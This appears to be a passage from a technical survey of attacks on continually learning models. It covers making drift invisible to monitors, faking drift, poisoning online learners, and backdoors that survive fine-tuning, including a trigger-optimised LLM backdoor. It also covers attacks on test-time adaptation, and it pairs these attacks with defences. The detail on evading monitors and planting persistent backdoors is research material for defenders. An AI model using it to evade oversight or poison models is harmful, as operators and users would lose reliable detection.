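Drift is easiest to hide when it affects something the monitor doesn't measure. In one experiment, *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) changed the relation between inputs and outcomes but left the input distribution unchanged. Jensen-Shannon divergence stayed far below its alarm threshold and the KS test detected no change, while the classifier's precision (the share of its positive predictions that are correct) fell substantially.

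*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes fraudsters who deliberately keep the statistical profile of legitimate transactions while changing the underlying fraud. Monitoring error rates could catch them, but only once the labels arrive.

The KS test also misses changes that affect only how features combine. Suppose two features are each 0 or 1 with equal probability and always match. If they start to always differ, each is still 0 half the time, so the test detects no change even though none of the old combinations occur any more.

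### Drift that cancels out within each window

Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024) proved in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* that the choice of windows can hide drift even from a statistical test that can tell any two distributions apart.

If a monitor compares each window of 100 examples with the 100 before it, an attacker can hide drift by alternating between 50 examples from distribution P and 50 from Q. Every window contains 50 of each, wherever it starts, so the windows always match.

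The theorem covers all monitors that compare pairs of windows. Let D_t(S) be the probability that an example arriving at time t falls in some set S. With unlimited data, the monitor misses the drift if and only if

average of D_t(S) over W₁ = average of D_t(S) over W₂

for every set S and every pair of windows W₁ and W₂ that it compares. The condition is sufficient because, if all the averages match, the two windows have the same distribution and there is nothing to find. It is necessary because any mismatch makes the distributions differ, and a perfect test would notice. A monitor therefore catches every possible drift only if no changing stream satisfies the equation.

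Which streams do satisfy it depends on the reference window. If the monitor updates after every example and its current window has length l, the answers are:

| Reference window | Drift that stays hidden |
|---|---|
| Slides along just behind the current window | Any pattern that repeats every l time steps |
| Fixed at the start of the stream | The same, if the pattern's average matches the reference |
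| Grows to include all earlier data | Only changes during the initial period, if the stream then stays constant at that period's average |

A growing reference window is the safest of the three. Monitors that update in chunks are worse than all three, because an attacker can hide any drift inside a chunk.

To construct a hidden drift for a finite stream, let v_i be the probability that example i comes from P rather than Q. For each pair of windows, the average of v over the first must equal the average over the second, which gives one linear equation. The attacker finds a non-constant solution to all the equations, rescales it to lie between 0 and 1, and draws each example i from P with probability v_i and from Q otherwise.

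Hinder and colleagues tested this on synthetic streams of 1,000 examples, using an MMD test and 500 runs per setting. For each run they recorded the smallest p-value in the stream, where a value near zero means the monitor found the drift. With a periodic stream and a sliding reference window, the 10th and 90th percentiles of these values were 0.27 and 0.39, far too high for an alarm. A fixed reference window of 150 examples revealed the drift in the same stream, with both percentiles at 0.00. The results matched the theory in all but one of the combinations they tried.

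To stay hidden from a detector with a fixed reference window, the drifting stream must have the same average distribution over every full window as the reference data. If the labels still follow the old rule, a frozen model's average error over a window can't change. The harm would come in short bursts, or from a model that updates during each phase and forgets what it learned in the other. The attacker must also know the window lengths and control the mix of the whole stream. Hinder and colleagues caution that such streams might be numerically unstable.

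Defenders can combine monitors, since a drift stays hidden only if it satisfies the equations of all of them. In a long stream, sliding windows of 100 and 150 examples together miss only patterns that repeat every 50. This attack doesn't work on monitors that look for any change inside a single window. The blind spot can be useful. In data from a water network, day-long windows flagged weekends, while week-long windows ignored the weekly cycle and mainly flagged a leak.

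The theorem assumes a monitor that reacts to any difference, however small. Real monitors have thresholds, so slow drift can also go undetected. Two of the three monitors that Berruz Chungata and colleagues used compare neighbouring batches or pairs of batches, and malware that changes a little in each batch might never set them off. The third draws a boundary around one batch, counts how many later files fall outside it, and keeps that boundary until the next alarm, so small changes can add up until they set it off. The study did not test attacks that exploit this difference. A maximum time between retrainings would limit how stale the model could get even if no alarm went off.

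### Adversarial malware with a penalty for looking unusual

Instead of timing the stream, an attacker can try to make each adversarial example inconspicuous. Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection*, did this with a white-box attack on a Windows malware classifier that describes each file by 2,381 features. Their attack looks for an altered file x′ that minimises

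L(f(x′), harmless) + α R(x′, x)

The first term pushes the classifier f towards the answer "harmless". The second penalises differences from the original file x, with α setting the strength of the penalty. For R they tried the ℓ2 distance (ordinary straight-line distance), a Kullback–Leibler penalty and an MMD penalty between batches of clean and altered files. They then measured drift by comparing the classifier's output probabilities for the clean and the altered malware. With a budget of 0.0005 per standardised feature, the results for iterated FGSM were:

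| Penalty | Jensen-Shannon | KS | Malware classified as harmless | Drift detected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0212 | 0.0183 | 3.10% | No |
| Kullback–Leibler | 0.0197 | 0.0159 | 3.09% | No |
| ℓ2 | 0.0124 | 0.0121 | 3.09% | No |
| MMD, polynomial version | 0.0565 | 0.0453 | 3.34% | Yes |
| MMD, linear version | 0.1099 | 0.0865 | 3.71% | Yes |

The ℓ2 penalty cut the Jensen-Shannon figure by about 40%, but this made no practical difference because the attack had already gone undetected without it. The attack also had little effect. Its 3.1% success rate counts all malware classified as harmless after the changes, including files the classifier would have missed without them. Acharya and Zhang don't report how many such files there were, but for a classifier with a little over 95% accuracy, they could account for most of the 3.1%.

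With n files in each window, a monitor using the KS test at the 5% level raises an alarm when the KS gap exceeds about 1.36 · √(2/n). Detecting a gap of 0.0183 takes about 11,000 files per window. The ℓ2 penalty raises that to about 25,000, while 500 would be enough to detect the linear MMD attack. These gaps apply when every file in the new window is adversarial. If only one in ten is, the gap shrinks to a tenth and the monitor needs a hundred times as many files. An attacker may therefore avoid detection better by mixing adversarial files with ordinary malware than by using any of these penalties.

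Larger budgets make attacks more successful but also cause substantial drift. At a budget of 0.1, the attack without a penalty succeeded 72.0% of the time, but its average PSI was 0.51, well above the usual threshold of 0.2. The Kullback–Leibler penalty gave 52.7% success with a PSI of 0.38. The MMD penalty, which looked worst at the tiny budget, did better on both measures, with 58.5% success and a PSI of 0.30. The ℓ2 penalty kept PSI below 0.1 even at a budget of 0.2, but success never rose above 3.5%.

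In the reported settings with a PSI clearly below the threshold of 0.2, no attack succeeded much more than 5% of the time. The best compromise was an MMD attack with a budget of 0.2 that stopped after ten steps and succeeded 19.9% of the time with a PSI of 0.200.

Despite the title, the classifier never updates, and a drift alarm has no consequences. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether an attack that avoids the alarm would keep an outdated model in use, or how an attack that triggers it would affect the next model. The attack also changes features directly, with no check that a working program could have the resulting features.

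### Faking drift

*Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) warned that attackers could manipulate drift detection. Korycki and Krawczyk later gave the first systematic account of how they might do this by poisoning a stream, and divided the attacks into two kinds.

An instance-based attack inserts separate corrupted examples, such as mislabelled ones. In a concept-based attack, the poisoned examples form a coherent group that looks like a new pattern in the data, so outlier filters don't remove them. When the data is stable, a fake pattern can trigger an unnecessary update. During real drift, it can contradict the change and slow or cancel the model's adaptation. If people label only the examples that look new, a fake pattern also takes up their time, even when they recognise it as fake.

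Korycki and Krawczyk write that instance-based attacks won't cause false alarms. DDM's own rule suggests that they can. Take the two-class model with a 10% error rate from before, and let an attacker flip the labels of 5% of new examples. The measured error rate on new data rises to

0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 14%

After about 1,200 more examples, some 60 of them mislabelled, the running total would typically cross the drift threshold.

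Their defence is a monitor that learns. It uses a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that stores a compressed description of recent examples and their labels. Detection works in four steps:

1. The network tries to reconstruct each example in a new batch from its compressed description.
2. The monitor averages the reconstruction errors over the batch.
3. It fits a line to the recent averages to find their trend.
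4. A statistical test checks whether the earlier trend helps to predict the new one. If it doesn't, the monitor signals drift.

Two additions are meant to protect the monitor from poisoned data. One limits how much extreme examples affect its training. The other models noise so that the network can switch off inputs that seem corrupted.

To score robustness, Korycki and Krawczyk define the Relative Loss of Robustness at poisoning level l as

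RLR_l = (M₀ − M_l) / M₀

where M₀ is performance on the clean stream and M_l performance on the poisoned one. A fall in accuracy from 80% to 60% would give 0.25, and a perfectly robust system would score 0. But their tables rank the highest values as best, so the printed figures can't be this loss. They may be the share of clean performance that remains, which would be 0.75 in the example. Their ranking makes sense on that reading, but the exact values are hard to interpret.

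The experiments used 12 streams, six artificial and six real. The attacks flipped the labels of 5% to 25% of the examples, or inserted between 10 and 100 fake concepts of 250 examples each. With all labels available, the robust monitor came first on every stream against both kinds of attack. Its scores averaged 0.82 for flipped labels and 0.75 for fake concepts. The strongest of the five existing monitors averaged 0.66 and 0.46. Removing the protections one at a time shows where the advantage comes from. These averages also include runs in which only 5% to 30% of the examples had labels:

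| Version of the monitor | Flipped labels | Fake concepts |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| Limit on extreme examples only | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| Noise model only | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.76 | 0.70 |

A monitor that learns is evidently not enough by itself. The limit on extreme examples helps most against scattered errors, and the noise model helps most against fake concepts.

But none of the attacks was designed to evade this monitor. The flipped labels were random, and the fake concepts came from standard data generators. The scores measure only the classifier's accuracy, not how many alarms were false or how much real drift the monitor missed. The monitor also relies on real drift becoming more common over time while poison stays a small part of the stream. An attacker could increase the poison gradually, as a real trend would grow. The monitor might then be unable to distinguish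 the two from the examples alone, and somebody would have to check where the examples came from.

Ordinary drift monitors may not react to poisoned data at all. *Online AutoML* (2026) tested EDDM, a variant of DDM that tracks the distance between errors, on poisoned data from networks of connected devices. None of its alarms coincided with examples whose labels the attacker had flipped, and few coincided with examples to which the attacker had added noise. Alarms that the poison triggered later may not have counted as matches, so this is stronger evidence that EDDM can't locate poison than that poison never affects it.

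### When the monitor chooses the training data

In some malware detection systems, the drift monitor also selects which files analysts examine and which files enter the next training set. Yang, Lie and Papernot attacked such a system in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026). In most of their experiments, analysts check the 500 files that look most drifted. Altered malware gets through only if the classifier labels it harmless and it is not among those 500.

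One of their monitors, CADE, trains a network to place similar files close together, then measures how far a new file is from the centre of each class. The researchers compared two ways of altering malware. One pushes it across the boundary of a substitute classifier, and the other moves it towards the centre of the harmless class in a substitute for CADE's network. In some cases, attacks that worked on the classifier worked poorly on the monitor. This makes sense because a file can cross the classifier's boundary and still look unlike a typical harmless program.

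Their attacker was more limited than Acharya and Zhang's, knowing only 10% of the training data. For Windows files, it could change just 17 of the 2,381 features, because changing the others could break the program.

The poisoning version is a backdoor attack that must first trigger the monitor and later evade it. The attacker adds a fixed pattern to harmless files, which keep their correct label. The monitor selects these files for training only if they look drifted. After the update, malware with the same pattern must look ordinary to avoid inspection by an analyst. Retraining may help the attacker here, because the system updates the monitor on the same files as the classifier, and the monitor can learn to treat the pattern as normal. Yang and colleagues made the attacker's task easier by assuming that every file added in the update was poisoned. In a real update, the attacker's files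 would have to rank among the most drifted in a pool that also included genuinely new software.

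## Poisoned data in the stream a model learns from

Poisoned data can change the model directly, as well as set off false drift alarms. Many systems that keep learning have no monitor to select their training data, so they train on whatever arrives. This may be labelled examples or, in some systems, the unlabelled inputs they receive in use. An attacker who can add or alter examples can then see how one poisoned example changes the model before choosing the next.

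### The final model or every model along the way

Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, distinguish two goals an attacker might have. Let f(w) measure the harm done when the model has weights w, for example its error rate. A semi-online attacker cares only about the model at the end of the stream:

maximise f(w_T)

A fully-online attacker cares about every state along the way:

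maximise f(w_1) + f(w_2) + … + f(w_T)

In both cases the attacker may change at most K examples and knows the whole stream in advance, including its order. The first goal suits an attack on a model that is trained on a stream and then deployed, while the second suits an attack on a model that learns while in use, such as a share price predictor.

The best time to poison a stream depends on whether the attacker wants to change the model's final state or its states throughout the stream. Suppose the model is a running average, w_{t+1} = w_t + 0.1(z_t − w_t), where z_t is the newest example. Raising the last example by 1 raises the final state by 0.1. Raising the example twenty places earlier by the same amount raises the final state by only 0.1 × 0.9²⁰, or about 0.012, because each later clean example shrinks the change by 10%. Added up over all the states, however, the earlier change has a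 total effect of about 0.89, compared with 0.1 for the later one.

Wang and Chaudhuri's attacks search for effective positions in the stream as well as harmful examples. The Incremental attack repeatedly alters whichever example has the largest effect on the attacker's objective. The Interval attack looks for the best run of K consecutive examples, and Teach-and-Reinforce poisons the start of the stream and then further examples at regular intervals.

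Attacks did more damage in the semi-online setting. Learners whose step size shrank quickly were easier to poison, probably because later clean examples can't correct the damage from early poison once the steps are small. Shrinking the steps to keep a model stable also slows its recovery from poisoning.

### Poisoning as a control problem

Real attackers rarely know what will arrive next. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, drop that assumption and treat poisoning as a control problem, in which the attacker steers the model while new data keep pushing it about. At each step the attacker sees the current model θ_t and the clean example z_t that has just arrived, and replaces the example with an altered one, a_t. The model then trains on a_t. The attacker's cost for the step is

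λ · g_nef(θ_t) + g_per(z_t, a_t)

The first term is low when the model behaves as the attacker wants, for instance when it is close to a target model or wrong on inputs the attacker has chosen. The second grows with the size of the alteration, and λ sets the balance between the two. The attacker minimises the expected sum of these costs over time, discounted by a factor γ per step.

The attacker can't see future examples, so they estimate the data distribution from the examples seen so far. They plan several alterations ahead, carry out only the first, and plan again when the next example arrives. Engineers call this method model predictive control and use it to run systems such as chemical plants. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, it came close to the best possible attack. A second version learned its strategy by trial and error, so it didn't need to know the model's update rule.

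They also proved a limit on how much the attacker loses by not knowing the true distribution. The extra cost is at most γC_max ε/(1 − γ)², where C_max is the highest possible cost of one step and ε is the error in the estimated distribution. The bound shrinks as the attacker sees more data, but it is loose. The total cost can't exceed C_max/(1 − γ), so with γ = 0.99 the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.01. The proof assumes that the clean data never drift, because drift would make the attacker's estimate out of date.

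### A teacher, a student and an attacker

Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, worked out exactly where such an attack leads in a simple case. A "teacher", which is a fixed function, gives each input its clean label. A "student" model learns from batches of these examples and uses each batch once. In between, an attacker who wants the student to learn a different target function alters the labels:

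altered label = (1 − a) · teacher's label + a · target's label

The label is clean when a = 0 and matches the target's when a = 1. The attacker tries to minimize both the student's distance from the target and the size of a. C is the weight on the size of a, so a high C means a weak attack. The result is a distance d, which is 0 if the student ends up matching the teacher and 1 if it matches the target.

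For a linear model and very large batches, a short calculation gives the answer. If the attacker keeps a constant, the student settles a fraction a of the way from the teacher to the target, so d = a. Apart from a common factor, the attacker's cost per step is then

½(1 − a)² + ½Ca²

which is lowest when 1 − a = Ca. The steady state is therefore

d = a = 1/(C + 1)

An attacker with C = 3 pulls the student a quarter of the way to the target, and one with C = 1 pulls it halfway.

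If the target is the exact opposite of the teacher, the halfway point is critical because the student's weights are (1 − 2d) times the teacher's. As d rises towards 0.5, the student's scores shrink but keep the right sign, so it still classifies every input correctly. Above 0.5, every sign is wrong, so accuracy drops from 100% to zero as C falls past 1. (The formula printed in the paper has its two sides swapped, but the explanation and plots are clear.) In this idealised case, an operator would get no warning of the collapse from accuracy alone, but could see the scores shrinking beforehand.

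With smaller batches, the exact optimum is hard to find, so Margiotta and colleagues analysed a greedy attacker, who looks only one update ahead and uses the same a for the whole batch. For batches of P examples with normally distributed inputs, the average student settles at

d = 1/( C · P/(P + 2) + 1 )

| Batch size P | d when C = 1 | Value of C at which d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 3 |
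| 10 | 0.55 | 1.2 |
| Infinite | 0.50 | 1 |

With the same amount of label tampering, the attacker pulls a student model three-quarters of the way to the target if it learns from single examples, but only half the way if it learns from huge batches. Some examples move the student towards the target more than others. With one example at a time, the attacker can alter the labels of those examples heavily and barely touch the rest, but a large batch averages these differences out. The student also fluctuates more with small batches, so its average accuracy declines gradually instead of collapsing at one point.

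Large batches don't give this protection if the attacker can choose a separate a for every example. The steady state is then d = 1/(C/3 + 1) for any batch size, or 0.75 at C = 1. Mixing in clean data helps more. If the attacker can alter only a fraction ρ of each large batch, d is about 1/(C/ρ + 1), which is 0.09 when ρ = 0.1 and C = 1. This assumes that the attacker doesn't know about the clean examples and so doesn't alter the others more strongly to compensate.

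The formulas also assume that the model is linear, the inputs are independent of one another, and the teacher never changes. They further assume that the student has finished learning the clean task before the attack starts, that the attacker can see the student's weights and cares about the long run, and that nobody filters the data.

Margiotta and colleagues relaxed some of these assumptions by attacking image classifiers that told handwritten 1s from 7s or cats from dogs. They trained a logistic regression and a small convolutional network in full, and only the last layer of two larger, pretrained networks. Each classifier's accuracy fell sharply once the attack passed a critical strength, and smaller batches again made the greedy attack more effective. But a trained teacher network supplied the labels, and the images didn't drift, so the tests don't show how an attack would interact with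 a real change in the data.

### Filters and the clean data they reject

A learner can filter the stream by checking each example before training on it. In *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019) studied such filters for linear classifiers, assuming that the attacker knows the filter. The simplest filter, which rejects inputs whose norm exceeds a limit, is a weak defense. Wang et al. proved that an attacker can still bring the model within any distance r of a target, using a number of poisoned examples that grows only with log(1/r).

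Stronger filters compare an example with the average of its class, computed from clean data that the attacker couldn't touch. One uses the ordinary distance to that average. Another, called Slab, measures distance only along the line that joins the two class averages, μ₊ and μ₋, and accepts an example x with label y if

|(μ₊ − μ₋) · (x − μ_y)| ≤ τ

With a single feature, class averages of 1 and −1, and τ = 1, the filter accepts positive examples between 0.5 and 1.5. If an attacker labels an input at −1 as positive, it scores 4 and the filter rejects it. But if drift moves the genuine positive class to 1.8, those examples score 1.6 and the filter rejects them too, so the model can't adapt to the change. Wang and colleagues tested only streams without drift, where this problem doesn't appear.

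Filters that remove poisoned data also discard some clean examples. In experiments where a tenth of the stream was poisoned, the error rate was usually lowest when the filter kept 70% or 90% of the examples. Stricter filters slowed learning, and looser ones let in too much poisoned data. The Slab filter worked best overall because it could block the attacks while keeping most of the clean data.

Poisoning also does more harm on harder tasks. For a task with one feature, Wang and colleagues proved that an attacker who adds one poisoned example for every ten clean ones can't cause errors on more than 10% of the clean examples. For a task with 10,000 features, where each clean example carries information about only one of them, the same attacker can almost certainly cause errors on at least half of the first million clean examples. The experiments showed the same pattern, with poison doing the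 least harm on a medical dataset with nine features and the most on film reviews. On the reviews, weakly defended classifiers made more errors than there were poisoned examples.

Another defence is to let outsiders supply inputs but not labels. This prevents the attacks of Margiotta and colleagues, which alter only labels, but Wang and colleagues proved that in some cases an attacker can still steer the model quickly by choosing which inputs to send. The defence also delays learning if people have to do the labelling.

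### Harmless-looking updates before a collapse

An operator who monitors accuracy can stop an attack that damages the model steadily. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) presents an attack that leaves accuracy almost intact until a single update ruins the model. Like catastrophic forgetting, this attack depends on conflicting gradients, in this case between the loss on the new batch and the loss on separate validation data.

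An ordinary poisoner alters the new batch so that the two gradients conflict. Pang and colleagues also use many earlier batches to bring the model to a state in which the gradients conflict strongly. They perturb each of these batches so that it increases the later conflict but still trains the model roughly as the clean batch would, which keeps accuracy up. The final "trigger" batch can then be entirely clean.

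In the most striking result, after 1,000 such updates, a single update on a clean batch cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.1% to 27.7%. The experiment simulated federated learning, in which many devices compute model updates and send them to a server. The attacker could tamper with the updates themselves.

An attacker who can alter only training images does much less damage. With a budget of 0.1 of the pixel range, a poisoned trigger batch alone lowered accuracy by 2.9 points, and preparation increased the drop to 11.0 points. The largest drop in that comparison, 12.0 points, also required changing the optimiser's momentum, which someone who only supplies data cannot control. The attacker perturbed every image during preparation and had full knowledge of the model and the trigger batch. In a further test with only a tenth of the images poisoned, the drop was 6.2 points.

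A common defence is gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient above a set length and so limits how far one update can move the model. In the federated simulation, the accuracy after the trigger batch was:

| Longest gradient allowed | Poisoned trigger only | Preparation, then clean trigger |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 41.1% | 21.7% |
| 10 | 72.1% | 27.7% |
| 1 | 83.4% | 69.5% |
| 0.1 | 83.7% | 81.0% |

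A limit of 1 stops the ordinary attack completely but not the prepared one, which works through many small steps. A limit of 0.1 prevents most of the prepared attack's effect at this setting, though a more aggressive preparation still lowered accuracy to 76.6%. Tight limits also slow learning from clean data.

Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery*, use an old copy of the model to find the poison. The attacker computes each perturbation against the current state, so an earlier state tends to respond to it differently. Their method gives each new image to both copies and compares the outputs. If they differ by more than a threshold, it runs PGD in reverse, changing the image slightly to lower its loss, until the difference is small enough or a set number of steps has passed. On CIFAR-10, starting from 86.3% accuracy, they report:

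| Defence | Accuracy after a clean stream | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 50.4% |
| Gradient clipping | 86.2% | 75.1% |
| Correcting every image | 77.2% | 75.3% |
| Correcting only suspicious images | 84.7% | 77.3% |

Selective correction avoids most of the harm that blanket correction does to clean data, but its advantage over clipping is small. On CIFAR-100, it was 1.6 points better than clipping under attack and 5.2 points worse on a clean stream. The test probably favors clipping, because the new images come from the same distribution as the old ones and a model that hardly changes loses nothing. On a drifting stream, clipping would limit updates that the model needs.

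The signal also depends on how old the saved copy is. For one network, a copy from four epochs earlier disagreed with the current model more on clean images than on poisoned ones. With a copy from 36 epochs earlier, the average disagreement was about two and a half times as large on poisoned images as on clean ones.

An attacker who knows about this defence can try to keep the two copies' outputs close. Zhu and colleagues added this constraint to the attack, and as they tightened it, the sudden drop in accuracy shrank from 30.0 to 5.4 points. This shows that hiding from the comparison makes the attack much less damaging. However, they tested an undefended model, so it remains unknown how much damage a carefully hidden attack could do to a model with the defence.

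### Spoiling classes the model has yet to learn

Most poisoning attacks on incremental learners try to make them forget. Kluss and Bunzel (2026), in *Catastrophic Learning*, instead try to stop a model from learning a class, in some cases before it has seen any examples of it. They call the poisoned data "learning blockers". Their classifiers learn ten classes in ten stages, and the attacker knows at least one class that is coming. They compared six attacks in 4,480 simulations by their count, half of them clean runs for comparison:

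| Attack | What the attacker does | Effect on the target class |
|---|---|---|
| Label-Exchange | Gives an earlier class's images the target's label | Accuracy down by up to 62 points on MNIST and 40 on CIFAR-10 |
| Full-Tensor-Exchange | Puts the target's images under an earlier class's label | Down by up to 60 points on MNIST, mixed on CIFAR-10 |
| Attraction-Coincident | Perturbs the target's own images towards an earlier class | Accuracy near zero |
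| Repulsion-Coincident | Perturbs the target's own images away from an earlier class | Accuracy near zero, with one exception |
| Attraction-Preceding | Perturbs an earlier class's images towards the target | Mixed, with several increases |
| Repulsion-Preceding | Perturbs an earlier class's images away from the target | Mixed, with drops of up to about 10 points |

In the Label-Exchange attack, the model learns to label handwritten 2s as "9". When real 9s arrive, the model already associates that label with another shape, and methods that protect old knowledge make the error harder to correct. With replay, some of the mislabelled 2s may also stay in memory and reappear in training at every later stage.

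The near-zero accuracies come from the two "coincident" attacks, which poison the class while the model is learning it. The evidence that an attacker can sabotage a class in advance is weaker. The two attacks that make small perturbations to an earlier class often did little, and with iCaRL the Attraction version improved accuracy on the target class in five of eight cases. The two exchange attacks had large effects in advance, but they swap the labels or images of an entire stage, so a person who looked at a few of the images labelled "9" would notice.

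Kluss and Bunzel argue that learning blockers are hard to detect because the harm appears later. But a model that has learned 2s as 9s will immediately fail on clean test images of 2s, and the Repulsion-Preceding attack lowered accuracy on the poisoned class itself by up to 70%. Testing each new class on trusted images before accepting the update should catch several of these attacks. If the poison is found later, the operator could restore a copy saved before the poisoned stage, but the model would lose everything it had learned since. Kluss and Bunzel tested no defences, but they suggest studying methods that remove the effect of one stage.

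### Backdoors that outlast updates

Forgetting can help the defender. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024) planted three well-known kinds of backdoor in the first of five CIFAR-10 training stages. All three stopped working after two or three more stages, as the network came to rely on other parts of the image.

They then built two backdoors that persist through later training. The first alters the code that computes the training loss, so it affects every stage. The second requires control of the training in only one stage. It puts the backdoor in the neurons that matter most to that stage's classes, because later training tends to change them little. In one network, the weights of such neurons changed by 0.05 on average over the later stages, compared with 0.36 for randomly chosen neurons. Across six learning methods, the second attack usually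 succeeded more than 90% of the time and never less than 82%. Someone who can only add examples to the stream has neither kind of access, so these attacks are more a risk of using borrowed code and pretrained models than of learning from open data streams.

Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) also study borrowed models, in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*. Their attacker plants a backdoor in a language model before releasing it, and users then fine-tune the model on clean data. The attack, P-Trojan, searches for a trigger phrase that makes the gradient of the backdoor's loss point in nearly the same direction as the gradient of an ordinary task's loss. An update that improves the ordinary task then tends to strengthen the backdoor too.

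On a model with half a billion parameters, an ordinary trigger gave a cosine similarity of 0.20 between the two gradients, where 1 means the same direction. Its success rate fell from 100% to 70% after fine-tuning on clean examples of the same task, judging the sentiment of film reviews. The optimised trigger had a similarity of 0.60 and still worked every time. After further training on programming and mathematics, it worked 99% to 100% of the time on all three models tested, the largest of which had 1.5 billion parameters.

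Those last figures come from runs in which the users also replayed clean sentiment examples during the further training. When Cui and colleagues left out replay on the largest model, the backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 67% and sentiment accuracy fell from 88% to 81%. The replayed examples contained no trigger, yet they preserved the backdoor along with the skill it was tied to. Freezing most of the model also kept the backdoor at 100%, but the model then solved only 9.8% of the programming problems, compared with about 46% under full training.

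Users could instead screen inputs for the trigger. The BadActs detector, which examines the model's internal activity, caught 99% of triggered inputs but also flagged 10% of clean ones. If one input in a thousand contained the trigger, only about 1% of the inputs it flagged would contain it.

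## Models that adapt to unlabelled inputs while in use

Test-time adaptation updates a deployed model on the unlabelled inputs it receives. Developers use it when inputs have changed since training, for example when a classifier trained on clear pictures now receives foggy ones. They don't have to label the new pictures or keep the training data. But the model learns from anyone who can send it an input, and with the most common methods, one user's input can change another user's answer.

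### How a model adapts without labels

Most methods work through batch normalisation, a step between the layers of many image classifiers. If z is the value of one internal feature for one image, the step computes

z′ = γ · (z − μ)/σ + β

where μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are a scale and a shift learned in training. An ordinary classifier uses values of μ and σ saved from its training data. If fog lowers the feature in every image, the saved mean is too high and later layers receive values they never saw in training. The simplest kind of test-time adaptation therefore recomputes both from the current batch of test images:

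μ = average of z over the batch

σ² = average of (z − μ)² over the batch

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, added a second step that makes the model's predictions more confident. They measure uncertainty by the entropy

H = −Σ p_c log p_c

where p_c is the probability the model gives to class c. With two classes, a 60/40 prediction has an entropy of 0.67 and a 90/10 prediction 0.33. Tent lowers the average entropy of each batch with one gradient step of size η:

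γ ← γ − η ∂H/∂γ, β ← β − η ∂H/∂β

These scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the model's parameters, and the other weights stay frozen. The method relies on confident predictions being right more often than uncertain ones. Because the gradient step uses no labels, it strengthens wrong predictions as well as right ones.

Adaptation can greatly reduce a model's error. CIFAR-10-C consists of CIFAR-10 test images with added noise, blur, fog and other corruptions. At the highest severity, Wang and colleagues measured an error rate of 40.8% without adaptation, 17.3% with recomputed statistics and 14.3% with Tent, so most of the improvement came from recomputing the statistics. Adaptation can also increase error. When a classifier trained on handwritten digits was tested on house numbers, Tent raised its error rate from 71.3% to 79.8%.

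By default, Tent predicts before it takes the gradient step, so the new γ and β take effect from the next batch. An attacker who distorts μ and σ can change the predictions for other images in the same batch, but the distortion does not carry over to later batches. Steering γ and β poisons the model for later users, as poisoning a labelled stream does, but the attacker does not need to supply labels.

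### One extreme input in a batch

Suppose that six users each send one image, and that a classifier looks at a single feature with γ = 1 and β = 0. It answers "stop sign" if the normalised value is positive and "speed limit" if it is negative. An attacker then replaces the last image with an extreme one:

| Feature values in the batch | Mean | Standard deviation | Normalised value of an image at 4 |
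|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 2, 4, 4, 5 | 3 | 1.41 | +0.71 (stop sign) |
| 1, 2, 2, 4, 4, 23 | 6 | 7.68 | −0.26 (speed limit) |

The two images at 4 haven't changed, but the classifier now gets both wrong. A defence called *MedBN* (2024) uses the median in place of the mean. The median is 3 in both batches, so both images would keep their correct label.

A real attacker can't set an internal feature directly, so they have to search for pixels that produce the desired value. A deep network also has many normalisation layers, so a distortion in one layer carries over into the next.

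### The first attacks

*Lethean Attack* (Perry, 2020) targets a related method called test-time training. The classifier also learns to predict how far a program has rotated an image (by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees), which needs no human labels. In use, it takes a gradient step on the rotation loss for each new image before classifying it. This step makes classification more accurate if the gradients of the rotation and classification losses agree and less accurate if they conflict, as with new and old data in catastrophic forgetting. Perry made them conflict by rotating training images before sending them. The program treats each incoming image as upright, so the classifier learns wrong rotation labels for images it was trained on.

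After about 1,000 of these images, accuracy on CIFAR-10 had fallen from 90.2% to about 10%, which is chance level. Noisy images and FGSM examples lowered accuracy more slowly, and random pixels did not lower it. The attacker supplied every input in this experiment and also had the training images.

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, introduced the distribution invading attack, which works through the batch statistics. The attacker knows the current model and can read the other images in the batch, but can't alter them. The attacker runs PGD on their own images to minimise

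L(f(x_victim; μ, σ), target label)

where μ and σ come from the whole batch, including the attacker's images. The attack usually ignores the gradient step on γ and β, so the attacker doesn't need to know which adaptation method the model uses. With batches of 200 images, the victim's image received the attacker's chosen label this often:

| Dataset | Malicious images | Recomputed statistics only | Tent |
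|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 10 | 25.9% | 23.2% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 40 | 92.8% | 83.9% |
| ImageNet-C | 5 | 80.8% | 75.7% |
| ImageNet-C | 10 | 99.5% | 98.7% |

The malicious images could have any valid pixel values. The attack still succeeded nearly every time on ImageNet-C when perturbations were limited to 8/255 and 32 of the 200 images were malicious. A version aimed at the whole batch used 20 malicious images and raised the error on benign ImageNet-C images from 47.8% to 79.0%.

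As a defence, Wu and colleagues blended the batch statistics with those saved from training:

μ̄ = τ μ_train + (1 − τ) μ_batch

and likewise for σ². If the training mean in the stop-sign example is 3 and τ is 0.6, the attacked mean drops from 6 to 4.2, which is closer but still too high for the images at 4. On ImageNet-C, this setting and an adversarially trained network together cut the success rate of 20 malicious images to about 20%, with little loss of accuracy. An attacker with more images could still succeed. Methods that adapt to each image separately avoid the problem, but they usually perform worse.

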